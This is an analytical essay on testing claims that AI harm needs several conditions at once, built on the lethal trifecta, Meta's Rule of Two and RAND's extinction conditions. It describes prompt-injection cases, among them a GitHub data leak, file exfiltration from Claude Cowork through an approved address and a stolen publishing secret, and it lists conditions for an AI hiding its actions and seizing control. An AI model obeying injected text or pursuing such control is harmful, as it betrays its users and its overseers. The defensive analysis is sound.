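# Testing claims that AI harm requires several conditions at once

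## What it means to say that AI harm requires several conditions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as reading email, opening web pages and editing files. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that such an agent puts its user's data at risk when it meets three conditions at once: it has access to private data, it reads untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could have created), and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, added that removing any one of the three "is enough to prevent the attack".

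The attack works by prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. For example, the attacker can send an ordinary email saying that the owner of the inbox would like all password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address. The agent reads this email along with the rest of the mail and cannot reliably tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's.

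Willison's conclusion rests on a conjunctive claim, a claim that a harm occurs only if all of several listed conditions hold. Writers on AI risk make such claims about harms ranging from a leaked password to human extinction. Some infer that we can prevent the harm by removing one condition, and others that the harm is unlikely because every condition must hold. Either inference can be sound only if the list is correct, and a plausible list is much easier to write than to check.

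### Necessary and sufficient conditions, and paths

A wood fire needs fuel, heat and oxygen. Each is a necessary condition, meaning one without which the outcome does not occur. A sufficient condition is one, or a set of them, that guarantees the outcome. Fuel is not sufficient for a fire, because wood can sit in a pile without burning. Conditions joined by "and" must all hold, while "or" requires at least one to hold and allows more.

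In the standard account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* describes it, if A is sufficient for B, then B is necessary for A, and "A only if B" is false only when A is true and B is false. This definition works for logic but can mislead people who are trying to prevent harm. If every wood fire gives off smoke, then smoke is a necessary condition of a wood fire, but fanning the smoke away does not put out the fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with "If you touch me, I'll scream", where the scream is not a condition of the touching. Anyone who wants to prevent a harm needs to find conditions that the harm depends on, rather than conditions that merely accompany it every time.

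A path is a set of conditions that together suffice for the harm, and one harm may have several paths. Fire does. Wood burns in air, but fuel can also burn in fluorine, with no oxygen present, and nitroglycerin carries its oxidiser inside its own molecules. Leaving nitroglycerin aside, we could write:

fire = fuel and heat and (oxygen or another oxidiser)

Fire needs an oxidiser, but the oxidiser does not have to be oxygen. A blanket that shuts out the air will smother burning wood, but not a fire fed by chlorine trifluoride, which keeps burning until the chemical runs out. The general claim that fire needs oxygen is therefore false. Oxygen is a necessary part of one set of conditions that together produce fire, but other sets can produce it without oxygen. Philosophers, following J. L. Mackie, call such a part an INUS condition.

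The familiar list of fuel, heat and oxygen also leaves out the chemical chain reaction that keeps a fire going. Some extinguishing agents work partly by breaking that reaction while all three are still present, so the three are not quite sufficient for fire. A firefighter can still put out a wood fire by removing one of them, because that only requires each to be necessary. But the list would mislead someone who used it to predict which woodpiles will burn.

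### Three lists

The distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions also applies to the trifecta. In June 2025 Willison wrote that if an agent combines the three features, an attacker "can easily trick it" into handing over private data. That is close to a claim of sufficiency. His August statement, that removing any one feature prevents the attack, is a claim of necessity, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. In May 2025, for example, the security firm Invariant Labs tested an agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. The firm posted a public request for more information about a project's author. The agent read the author's private repositories and published descriptions of them, including one that documented a planned move to South America. Because all three features were present, the demonstration could not show that removing one would prevent such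 a leak.

More recent evidence also bears only on whether the three features are sufficient, not on whether they are necessary. In August 2026 Willison reported on a test by the firm Trajectory Labs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in a mode that automatically screens the agent's actions. The testers made 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models, and none succeeded. If results like these hold up, the three features no longer suffice for theft from such an agent, because the system must also let the injected instruction through, which is a fourth condition. Willison was not ready to conclude this, and described an attack through a malicious software package that no version of the mode seemed able to stop.

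Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule, which the company published in October of that year. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

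"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a human who approves its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email assistant that receives a spam message designed to turn it against its user. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), block its access to real data (removing B), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a human checks the draft (removing C).

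Adding "change state" to the list is a small but important change from the trifecta, because it extends the rule to a wider range of harm. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change because the trifecta covers only data theft, and an injected instruction can do worse. The last property now holds if either of its two parts does. This makes it harder to refute as a condition of harm, since fewer cases of harm will lack it. It is also harder to remove, because the developer has to take away both parts. Whether an agent with only two of the properties is safe is disputed.

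The third list concerns a harm that has never happened. In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, described in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* what an AI would need in order to cause human extinction. It would have to:

- set itself the objective of causing extinction;
- gain control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical plants;
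- persuade humans to help, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed;
- carry on without humans to support it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four conditions would fail. The RAND report behind the article words the list a little differently. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report's version requires that the AI be able to "integrate with" key cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control). An AI that a utility has connected to its own grid would meet that condition but might not meet Vermeer's "gain control" condition. Anyone testing the list therefore has to use one wording throughout.

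The team looked at nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change, and the four conditions are supposed to hold for every scenario. The Sociable reports fewer requirements for individual scenarios. For deliberate heating of the climate, it lists the objective and the ability to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing and conceal what is going on. It does not list survival without humans, though this may be implied. If a condition were necessary for the pathogen scenario but not for the climate scenario, it would not be necessary for extinction.

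### Prevention and estimation

In the preventive use of a conjunctive claim, people conclude that removing one of the listed conditions would make us safe from this harm. In the estimating use, they conclude that the harm is unlikely because several conditions must all hold. The two uses need different support, as a small example shows.

Suppose the harm is that an attacker damages the owner of an email agent, by any means. One path is the trifecta: the agent reads strangers' text and has private data and can send information out. A second path is shorter: the agent reads strangers' text and can delete files. Willison points to this kind of case, noting that the trifecta is about stealing data and that malicious instructions alone could be enough where the agent's tools can do damage without leaking anything. In symbols, with U for untrusted text, P for private data, E for external communication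 and D for deletion:

harm = (U and P and E) or (U and D)

Removing a condition prevents a harm only if every path to the harm contains that condition. A developer who removes E prevents the theft but not the deletion, while removing U prevents both. E is necessary for data theft but not for damage in general, so a claim about E can be true of one and false of the other, and people switch between the two without noticing.

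Prevention does not depend on how likely the other conditions are. If U is really gone, it makes no difference whether P has a chance of one in ten or nine in ten. Estimation does depend on it. Let U, P and E each have a probability of 0.5 for some future agent, and D a probability of 0.2 (the figures are invented). Someone who knows only the trifecta might multiply 0.5 by itself three times and report a risk of 12.5%. If the four conditions are independent of one another, the true figure with both paths is

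0.5 × (0.25 + 0.2 − 0.05) = 0.2

or 20%. The overlooked path has added more than half as much again.

Even if we ignore deletion and assume the trifecta is the only path, the estimate can still be badly wrong. People who connect an agent to their inbox tend to give it everything at once, so P might have a probability of 0.9 when U holds, and E a probability of 0.9 when both U and P hold. The risk would then be 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40%, even though each condition on its own can still have a probability of no more than 0.5. In this case the list of conditions is correct, and the error is in the probabilities. If we don't know how three necessary conditions of probability 0.5 depend on one another, we can conclude only that the harm has a probability of at most 0.5. A stage-by-stage estimate gets most of its force from multiplying the probabilities, and that step needs its own justification.

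The RAND list can be used in both ways. The team states that an AI lacking any one requirement would fail, which is the preventive form. The article's subtitle, "A little math tells us it wouldn't be that easy", has the estimating form. But Vermeer does not multiply any probabilities, so a reader who comes away with a small number did not get it from the article. Vermeer also writes that the team doubted the value of percentage forecasts of extinction for policymaking. The article calls it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

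### Why people want such lists, and what a wrong one costs

This kind of claim appeals to engineers because a condition is something they can switch off. The alternative is usually a filter meant to recognise attacks, and Willison (2025) argues that in security a filter that works 99% of the time is inadequate, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, a hundred attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

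OpenAI has built a product on the other approach. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that disables or restricts tools an attacker could use to send data out. Web browsing, for example, reaches only stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network. Willison (2026) approved of the setting, which he saw as a way to limit the external-communication condition without relying on an AI's judgement. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) builds the trifecta into an automatic permission filter. In the paper's example, when an agent would receive permission both to read a database and to send external email, the filter removes the email permission.

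Policymakers have a similar motive. With a short list of conditions, they know what to monitor and can choose the condition that is easiest to control. But not every subject supports a short list. On loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists some relevant capabilities, labels the list non-exhaustive, and reports that experts do not agree on which combination, or what level, an AI would need. Such a list is useful for deciding what to measure, but nobody can infer safety from the absence of one item on it.

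If a list of conditions omits a path to harm, people become less careful where harm is still possible. A developer who has closed the outward channel, for example, may feel free to give the agent a deletion tool. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, warns that data may still escape through connected apps or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", and that an injected instruction can still distort an answer. If a list includes a condition that the harm does not need, people take precautions that don't help and can give up a lot for them. The setting switches off ChatGPT's agent and deep-research functions, which is worthwhile only if the outward channel matters to the harm in question. When someone uses a wrong list for an estimate, the error may go unnoticed for a long time, and if the harm is extinction, nobody would be left to correct it.

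A safeguard meant to remove one condition can fail even when the list of necessary conditions is correct. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, allowed outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. In January 2026 Willison described how the security firm Prompt Armor got files out anyway. Anthropic's own address was approved, so the injected instructions had the agent upload the files there, into the attacker's account. The theft still required external communication, which the designers wrongly believed they had removed.

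### An order of work

Someone who wants to test a conjunctive claim can proceed roughly as follows.

1. Write down the harm, the conditions and the "ands" and "ors" between them. Decide whether the claim is one of necessity, of sufficiency or of both, and describe a counterexample case: one in which the harm occurred although a supposedly necessary condition was absent.
2. Choose cases by a rule fixed in advance, and record for each one which conditions held.
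3. With many cases, compare the combinations of conditions they show. Where a condition comes in degrees, ask how much of it the harm needs.
4. With a single incident, ask the but-for question: would the harm have occurred had this one condition been absent and the rest unchanged? If it is possible to re-run the incident without the condition, do so.
5. If the harm has never happened, look for parts of the claim that present-day evidence could refute, and examine the argument for each of the others.
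6. Put probabilities on the conditions only after this, each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.
7. Search for paths that the list leaves out, preferably with the help of someone who did not write it.

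## Stating the claim so that a case could refute it

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) worked out what experts can mean when they report that an electrical short circuit caused a house fire. They do not mean that the short circuit was necessary for a fire, since they know that someone might have started one by knocking over a lighted oil stove. They also do not mean that it was sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire if nothing inflammable had been nearby or if an efficient sprinkler had been in the right spot.

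Mackie's answer was that the short circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together sufficed for the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have sufficed without it. He called this an INUS condition:

- I: the short circuit is insufficient by itself.
- N: it is a necessary part of its set, because inflammable material and a missing sprinkler do not start a fire on their own.
- U: the set is unnecessary, because a fire can start by another path, such as the stove.
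- S: the set is sufficient.

In symbols, with A for the short circuit, X for the rest of its path and Y for all the other paths together:

fire = (A and X) or Y

For the claim to hold, neither A nor X can be sufficient on its own. We can make the claim without knowing everything that X and Y contain. In one of Mackie's examples, we know that eating sweets causes tooth decay, even though some people's teeth resist it and we can say only roughly what other conditions are needed.

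As Mackie acknowledged, "necessary" is a little too strong for the N in INUS, because something else might have done the same job. An email agent can leak data in an outgoing message, but Willison points out that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can also carry data out. Any one of these channels completes the path when the others are missing. "Non-redundant" is more accurate, because without at least one channel, the rest of the path does not lead to a theft.

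### One path or every path

The formula reveals a common mistake in conjunctive claims, which is to treat a condition that one path needs as one that every path needs. Suppose investigators establish that an attacker could not have robbed a user if the agent had lacked an outgoing channel. This shows that the channel was a non-redundant part of the path this theft took. But neither this theft nor fifty more by the same path would show that harm to users requires an outgoing channel, because Y may contain paths without one.

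A condition is necessary for the outcome only if every path to the outcome includes it. In Mackie's example, every path to yellow fever includes infection with the virus, but infection is not sufficient, since some people are immune.

A claim of necessity is easy to refute, at least in principle. On the account Mackie adopts, "A is necessary for the outcome" means that every case of the outcome is a case with A, so one counterexample refutes it. The claim that A is an INUS condition is much harder to refute, because its defender can later fill in X (the conditions that must accompany A) and Y (the other paths to the outcome). Mackie conceded that no observation conclusively falsifies such a claim, though evidence can still count against it. Suppose a fire follows A, and investigators later notice that K was present too. If they then find a fire with K but without A, and no fire with A but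 without K, they have lost their reason for blaming A, though A might still belong to some path to fire.

A single theft without an outgoing channel refutes the claim "theft requires an outgoing channel." If a writer responds to such a case by saying instead that "an outgoing channel contributes to theft," no single case can refute the new claim. The weaker claim may well be true, but it doesn't support the conclusion that closing the channel makes the user safe.

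### The causal field

Mackie observed that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. If we are asking about human beings in general, the answer includes the virus. If we are asking about people who have all been exposed to the virus, the answer has to be something that differs among them. Mackie used the term "causal field" for the background we hold fixed when we ask such a question. Whether to treat a feature as a condition or as part of the field is largely an arbitrary choice, but it cannot be both, because something present throughout the field cannot explain why the outcome occurs in one part of it and not in another.

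*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates the same point with poultry. Some fowl develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn will conclude that the trait is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some of the birds white corn, will conclude that diet causes it. Each farmer identifies only the condition that varies on their own farm.

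The trifecta also rests on a background assumption, that language models follow instructions in whatever text they read. Its three conditions cover only what an agent can read and reach. When Willison drew up the list, he could treat this weakness as common to all models. Meta wrote the assumption into its rule, which applies only until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Once some models resist it and others do not, the weakness becomes a condition that varies, and anyone who repeats the claim has to say which models it covers.

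### Causes as slices of a pie

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of disease that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is built on a schema like Mackie's. The model represents each path to the disease as a pie and each condition on that path as a slice, and the disease begins when a pie is complete. Every slice is necessary within its own pie. A slice that appears in all the pies is also necessary for the disease, although it never fills a pie alone. In *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, the tuberculosis bacterium is such a slice for tuberculosis.

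Rothman and Greenland stress that removing a cause can prevent a substantial amount of disease even if the cause is neither necessary nor sufficient. Removing one condition stops every combination that includes it from causing disease, even if nobody knows what the other conditions are. Removing one condition can therefore be good advice even when it is not necessary for the harm, but doing so does not guarantee that no harm remains.

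The model also corrects a tempting way of dividing up blame. Rothman and Greenland give invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years:

| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

If the differences are causal, then among people who do both, 9 of every 12 cases (75%) would not have occurred without smoking, and 8 of 12 (67%) would not have occurred without drinking. The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases needed both. Similarly, if screening inputs would have prevented 75% of a company's agent incidents, restricting permissions alone might still have prevented more than 25% of them.

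Slices do not have to act at the same time. In another of Rothman and Greenland's examples, a head injury damages someone's balance and, years later, contributes to a fall on an icy path that breaks their hip. Similar delays can occur in agents with a memory. In a paper that Willison reviewed, Google researchers warned that an agent may store an injected instruction as if it were a fact, which could influence a later, unrelated session. When someone claims that several conditions must hold "at once", it helps to ask whether they must hold at the same moment or only belong to the same causal path.

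A slice can also be the absence of something. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes an imaginary disease with five pies, one of which needs a certain exposure and another its absence. Removing the exposure could therefore protect some people and harm others. Safeguards can have this double effect. In August 2026 Willison reported on tests in which an automatic screening mode let malicious software start. Anthropic's Claude detected the software and tried to shut it down, but the screening mode blocked the command.

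### Objections to Mackie

One objection is that Mackie's analysis misses real causes when a backup is waiting. In one example, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but the head of their organisation would have sent others if they had not. Mackie said in 1965 that Smith and Jones caused the crime. Strevens (2007) says in *Mackie Remixed* that Mackie had come to deny this by his 1974 book, and thinks he gave up too easily.

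In Strevens's example, a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball while the sultan's mother stands ready to throw another if he fails. We can list true statements that together guarantee the breakage: the prince threw the ball in a certain way, nothing interfered with it, the jar stood in its path, and the laws of physics hold. If we remove the throw, the remaining statements no longer guarantee the breakage. The list need not mention the mother, so her presence does not stop the prince's throw from being a cause. If she throws a moment after the prince, her ball is not a cause, because a list on which it breaks the jar would have to include the false statement that the jar was still standing when it arrived. The INUS analysis can therefore handle backups, although they complicate the investigation of single incidents.

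Regularities produced by a common cause are more damaging. In Strevens's version, a sultan orders horns on the European and Asian shores of the Bosphorus to sound at the same moment, and the troops on each shore assemble when they hear their own horn. The Asian troops therefore assemble whenever the European horn sounds. By Mackie's formula, the European horn is a cause of their assembling, although they cannot hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) recounts how this problem did much to discredit theories that reduce causation to regular succession.

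Strevens repairs the analysis by counting a set of conditions as sufficient only if each step from the conditions to the outcome corresponds to a real causal process. The European horn no longer counts as a cause, because its sound never crosses the water. The repair takes for granted the causal connections that Mackie had hoped to explain. Someone testing a claim about AI harm can accept that limitation, but has to look for a mechanism as well as a pattern.

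If a setup screen connects an agent to its owner's inbox and calendar with one click, every email theft will involve an agent with calendar access. The record will then contain no counterexample to the claim that email theft requires calendar access, even though disconnecting the calendar would not prevent any thefts. A record without counterexamples supports a claim of necessity only together with an account of how the condition contributes to the harm. Refuting the claim requires no such account, because one email theft involving an agent without calendar access would be enough.

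Strevens also limits his theory to deterministic processes, and language models are not deterministic as people normally run them. The same malicious email may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, which makes strictly sufficient conditions hard to find. Necessity can still be tested, because a single case of the harm occurring without a condition shows that the condition isn't necessary.

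### Rewriting a claim

These points suggest a way to rewrite a conjunctive claim before looking at any cases.

1. Name the outcome in words that do not mention the conditions. Say who suffers it and how bad it has to be.
2. Name the population and the period, along with anything else the claim holds fixed.
3. Give each condition a test that someone could apply without knowing whether the harm occurred, and say when the condition has to hold.
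4. Say whether each condition is necessary by definition, by natural law or in practice.
5. Write the claim as "in every case of this outcome, in this population and period, this condition was present", and describe a case that would refute it.

The third step usually takes the most work. Rothman and Greenland consider even "smoking" too vague for a causal claim. They want to know what people smoked, whether it had a filter, how they inhaled, when they started and how long they smoked. Some conditions in computer security are easier to define. Meta named its rule after one that the developers of the Chromium browser adopted in 2019. Under the Chromium rule, as Willison quotes it, code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A reviewer can check the language by opening the file, before anything goes wrong.

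The fourth step matters because different kinds of necessity require different evidence. Fire needs an oxidiser by natural law, so anyone who reports a fire without one should expect others to check the measurements first. The RAND team's condition that an AI would have to persuade humans to help is at most necessary in practice. It depends on what machines cannot yet do for themselves, and better robots could make it false, so the claim should state the date it applies to.

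A condition can be necessary merely by definition, which is easy to overlook because a definition can grow out of a discovery. According to *Health and Disease Are Dynamic Complex-Adaptive States*, a cause that belongs to every sufficient set typically becomes part of the outcome's "causative definition". If doctors diagnose tuberculosis only when they find the bacterium, a patient with the same symptoms but no bacterium has some other disease, so no patient can be a counterexample. Mackie insisted that his claim about yellow fever was different, since we can specify the virus and the disease independently. Such clean separation is not typical, and *Causal models in epidemiology* treats smallpox, with its single virus and unmistakable symptoms, as an exception.

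### The trifecta rewritten

The claim "theft by prompt injection requires untrusted content" is true by definition. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses it for the problem of mixing trusted and untrusted content in the same context. If an agent gave away data without having read anything untrusted, it did not suffer a prompt injection by his definition, so no incident can refute or support the claim. A developer can still rely on the claim, since an agent that truly reads nothing untrusted is certain to be free of prompt injection, but it does not rule out other harms.

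Incidents could test the claim if we changed the outcome to "an agent passed private data to someone its user had not authorised". The Google paper describes a counterexample in which a user asks an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike. The other two conditions need similar treatment.

| Condition | Why the usual wording is hard to refute | A version that a case could refute | A case that would refute it |
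|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It is part of the definition of prompt injection | Before every unauthorised disclosure, the agent had read text from an outsider | The agent emails the wrong Mike |
| Private data | An agent cannot leak what it cannot read | Every disclosure came from an agent connected to a store of private data | The agent leaks something its user typed into the request |
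| External communication | It covers any channel that could carry the data out | Every theft came from an agent able to reach addresses off an approved list | The thief uses an approved address |

The last of these cases has already occurred, in the attack on Claude Cowork that went through Anthropic's own approved address. The attack refutes the narrower claim but not Willison's, because his condition covers whatever channel a thief turns out to have used. His wording suits a warning, but a developer has to switch off particular channels and needs the narrower claim to judge whether that will be enough.

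### The dispute over the Rule of Two

Willison's warning that the three conditions are dangerous together leaves open whether any two of them are safe. Advice to remove one condition does not assume that each is necessary if the aim is only to block one path to the harm. If the aim is to prevent the harm altogether, the advice does assume this, because the developer may choose which condition to remove, and so every path must require all three. If Willison's advice about the trifecta is read as advice about data theft by prompt injection, the assumption is true largely by definition. The Rule of Two covers more kinds of harm, and the assumption proved harder to defend there.

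Meta wrote that if an agent has no access to sensitive data or systems, an injection that reaches it "will result in no meaningful impact". A diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe". Willison praised the rule, then added the correction that an agent that reads untrustworthy input and can change state may do harm even without sensitive access. In Rothman's terms, those two properties would form a complete pie without the third. Willison regretted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

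Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive" covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without such access can still write and communicate, but not with "any systems that matter" to its user's security. For instance, it might run in a tight sandbox cut off from the company's real systems. Meta also changed the label on the pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

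The reply answers some apparent counterexamples. An agent that can delete its owner's files has access to a sensitive system on this reading, so it has all three properties. But if a system counts as sensitive whenever serious damage to it is possible, then serious damage involves sensitive access by definition, and no case could refute the rule, just as none could refute the claim about untrusted content. A developer can avoid this by listing the sensitive systems before any incident.

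The disagreement is partly about whose harm counts. Ayzenberg wrote about outcomes for the agent's user. One of Meta's examples of an acceptable design is a research assistant that fills in forms and sends many requests to arbitrary web addresses. If hijacked, this assistant could post spam on strangers' sites while its user lost nothing. Willison's two-slice pie is correct if harm to anyone counts, and Meta could accept that, since it excludes the spread of spam from what the rule protects against.

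Meta also says that the rule targets only the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in its answers. It adds that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning, so it recommends the rule as a supplement to other precautions. By August 2026, Willison advised combining a sandbox, restricted network access and monitoring, with no credentials exposed. Someone who was sure they had removed a truly necessary condition would not need these other precautions.

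The power to "change state" also needs a clearer test. A commentator on Meta's rule asked whether this includes the agent's internal state, which they thought would matter for agents with a persistent scratch pad. The rule applies within a session. If writing to a scratch pad does not count as changing state, an agent could save a malicious note from outside in a session without sensitive access, then act on it in a later session where it reads nothing new from outside. Both sessions would appear to obey the rule.

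An attack on the coding tool Cline, which Willison files under prompt injection, shows that the definition of "sensitive access" can determine whether a case counts against the rule. The attacker stole publishing secrets that belonged to a separate nightly release process, and somebody used the opening to publish an altered version of the tool. If "sensitive access" means that the manipulated agent could itself read the secrets, the condition may have been absent, and the attack would then count against the rule. If it means that something the agent wrote could reach a process holding the secrets, the condition was present.

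## Choosing and coding the cases

Consider the claim that nobody steals data from an AI agent unless the agent has read text from an outsider ("outside text" for short). Every agent belongs to one of four groups:

| | Data stolen | No data stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read outside text | Fits the claim | Does not contradict the claim |
| Agent read no outside text | Refutes the claim | Fits the claim |

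Only a theft from an agent that had read no outside text would contradict the claim that theft requires the agent to have read such text. This might happen through a malicious plug-in that the agent's owner installed. Agents that read strangers' email without losing data do not contradict the claim, however many there are, because theft may also require other conditions.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

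Every refuting case is a theft, so the natural plan is to collect thefts and check each one for outside text. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, and many warn against it. They are right when the goal is to estimate how much a condition raises the risk of a harm. A regression run only on cases chosen by their outcome gives a biased estimate, and adding more such cases does not remove the bias.

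Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, argues that claims of necessity can be tested using only cases where the outcome occurred. The main example is a simplified version of Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, that a social revolution occurs only if the state is in crisis. To test it, a researcher should collect revolutions and check whether a crisis preceded each one. The American crisis of 1876 led to no revolution, which would refute the claim that crises are sufficient but doesn't affect the claim that they are necessary.

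The political scientist Barbara Geddes had tested the theory on Latin America, taking a lost war or lost territory in the previous 20 years as the sign of a crisis. She found that a revolution followed only one defeat, Bolivia's in 1935, and did not follow five others. As Dion points out, those five are irrelevant to whether a crisis is necessary for revolution. The revolutions in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 do count against the theory, because neither followed such a defeat.

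When testing whether a condition is necessary, it is a mistake to select cases by that condition. Skocpol came to the French Revolution through the literature on political development in western Europe, which focuses on state crises. Someone who looks for revolutions by reading about crises will find ones that involved crises. Similarly, someone who collects thefts from a blog about prompt injection will find that the AI system had read outside text in every case.

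Harmless cases still help show whether the condition is trivially common. If every agent in use reads outside text, every robbed agent will have read some, whether or not reading it contributed to the robbery.

### The dispute over harmless cases

In *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, Seawright (2002) argued that looking only at cases with the outcome wastes evidence. If researchers define the population carefully, every case in it bears on the claim. In a reanalysis of two well-known studies, sampling from all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only those with the outcome.

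This view has some logical support. "Every robbed agent had read outside text" is equivalent to "every agent that had not read outside text was not robbed", so an unharmed agent that reads no outside text also fits the claim. Philosophers call this puzzle the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white shoe seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. A common answer is that the shoe is evidence, but very weak evidence.

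We can work out how little with invented numbers. Suppose the claim is false, and that 1,000 agents divide up like this:

| | Data stolen | No data stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read outside text | 5 | 495 |
| Agent read no outside text | 5 | 495 |

Half of all thefts would involve outside text if the claim were false, and all of them would if it were true, so each randomly chosen theft that involves outside text doubles the odds in favour of the claim. Among agents that read no outside text, 99% would be unharmed if the claim were false and 100% if it were true. Each unharmed agent picked from this group therefore raises the odds by only about 1%, and it takes about 69 such agents to equal one theft.

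Unharmed agents that do read outside text are harder to judge. If the claim were true, the five thefts in the bottom row could not have happened. Thieves might instead have robbed five other agents that read outside text, or there might have been five fewer thefts. Seawright objects that earlier authors held fixed either the total number of harms or the total number of cases with the condition under both hypotheses, which researchers are not generally entitled to do. If both totals can change, any case may carry some information. Braumoeller and Goertz (2002) replied in *Watching Your Posterior*, describing Seawright's technique as a fundamental critique of Dion's procedure and their own.

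When the harm is rare, a theft is far more informative than an uneventful deployment and deserves most of the effort. Harmless cases matter more when harm would be frequent if the claim were false. Suppose testers attacked every agent and, if the claim were false, would succeed half the time against agents that read no outside text. One such agent that survived would then count for as much as one theft. Whether harm is rare or frequent, the harmless cases must be ones in which it could have happened. Pocket calculators, for example, read no outside text and leak no data, but they don't support the claim because they could not have leaked any.

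The choice of cases also affects how researchers score a claim. The necessity consistency of a condition is the share of cases with the outcome in which the condition was also present. In the table it is 5 out of 10, or 0.5. Schneider and Rohlfing (2012), in *Does set-relational causation fit into a potential outcomes framework?*, instead divide the number of unharmed cases without the condition by the number of all cases without it, and ask for a value of at least 0.9. By that measure the same table scores 495 out of 500, or 0.99, so the claim passes even though it fails in half of all thefts. The two measures are equivalent only if there are no exceptions, although Schneider and Rohlfing describe them as equivalent and note that the one based on cases with the outcome is more common.

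### How many cases are enough

Dion calculates that very few cases can be enough to support a claim of necessity. Suppose a researcher initially considers it equally likely that crises are necessary for revolutions and that half of all revolutions have a crisis by chance. One revolution with a crisis raises the probability of necessity to 67%, four in a row raise it to 94%, and five raise it above 95%.

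The number of cases needed depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. If the rival is that 90% of revolutions have a crisis, the researcher needs nearly 30 cases in a row that have one. If the researcher also starts out giving the claim of necessity only a 10% chance of being true, they need 49.

A safer question is how common exceptions could be, given that none has turned up. Let p be the share of harms that occur without the condition. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no exception in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

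(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Cases without an exception | Approximate bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

The five cases that satisfied Dion's calculation are compatible with exceptions in up to 45% of revolutions. This does not contradict Dion's result, because Dion compared necessity with one particular rival hypothesis, while the bound allows for every possible rate of exceptions. Even if thirty thefts all involved outside text, up to almost one theft in ten could still happen without it. Adding more cases without exceptions would lower the bound but never bring it to zero.

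The bound also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the harms. Suppose that 20% of thefts happen without outside text, but that journalists report these a tenth as often as the others. Only about 2.4% of reported thefts will then be exceptions, and a collection of 30 has nearly an even chance of containing none. If it contains none, the researcher would report a bound of 9.5% when the true rate is 20%. Collecting more reports would not fix this, because the bound would move towards 2.4%.

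Cases that are not independent cause a similar problem. If one security researcher tries the same trick on 30 products, the result is closer to one case than to 30. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe how one system can harm many people in nearly the same way. The database's team has proposed the name "variants" for incidents that have the same causes, involve the same systems and produce similar harms. Someone applying the 3/n rule should count a group of variants as one case.

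### One catalogue, two answers

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the choice of cases can matter. The project, called ROGUE-AI, used AI agents to search the web for incidents that involved other AI agents and were first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. It later re-ran many of these incidents in simulation, but the catalogue is useful even without the simulations.

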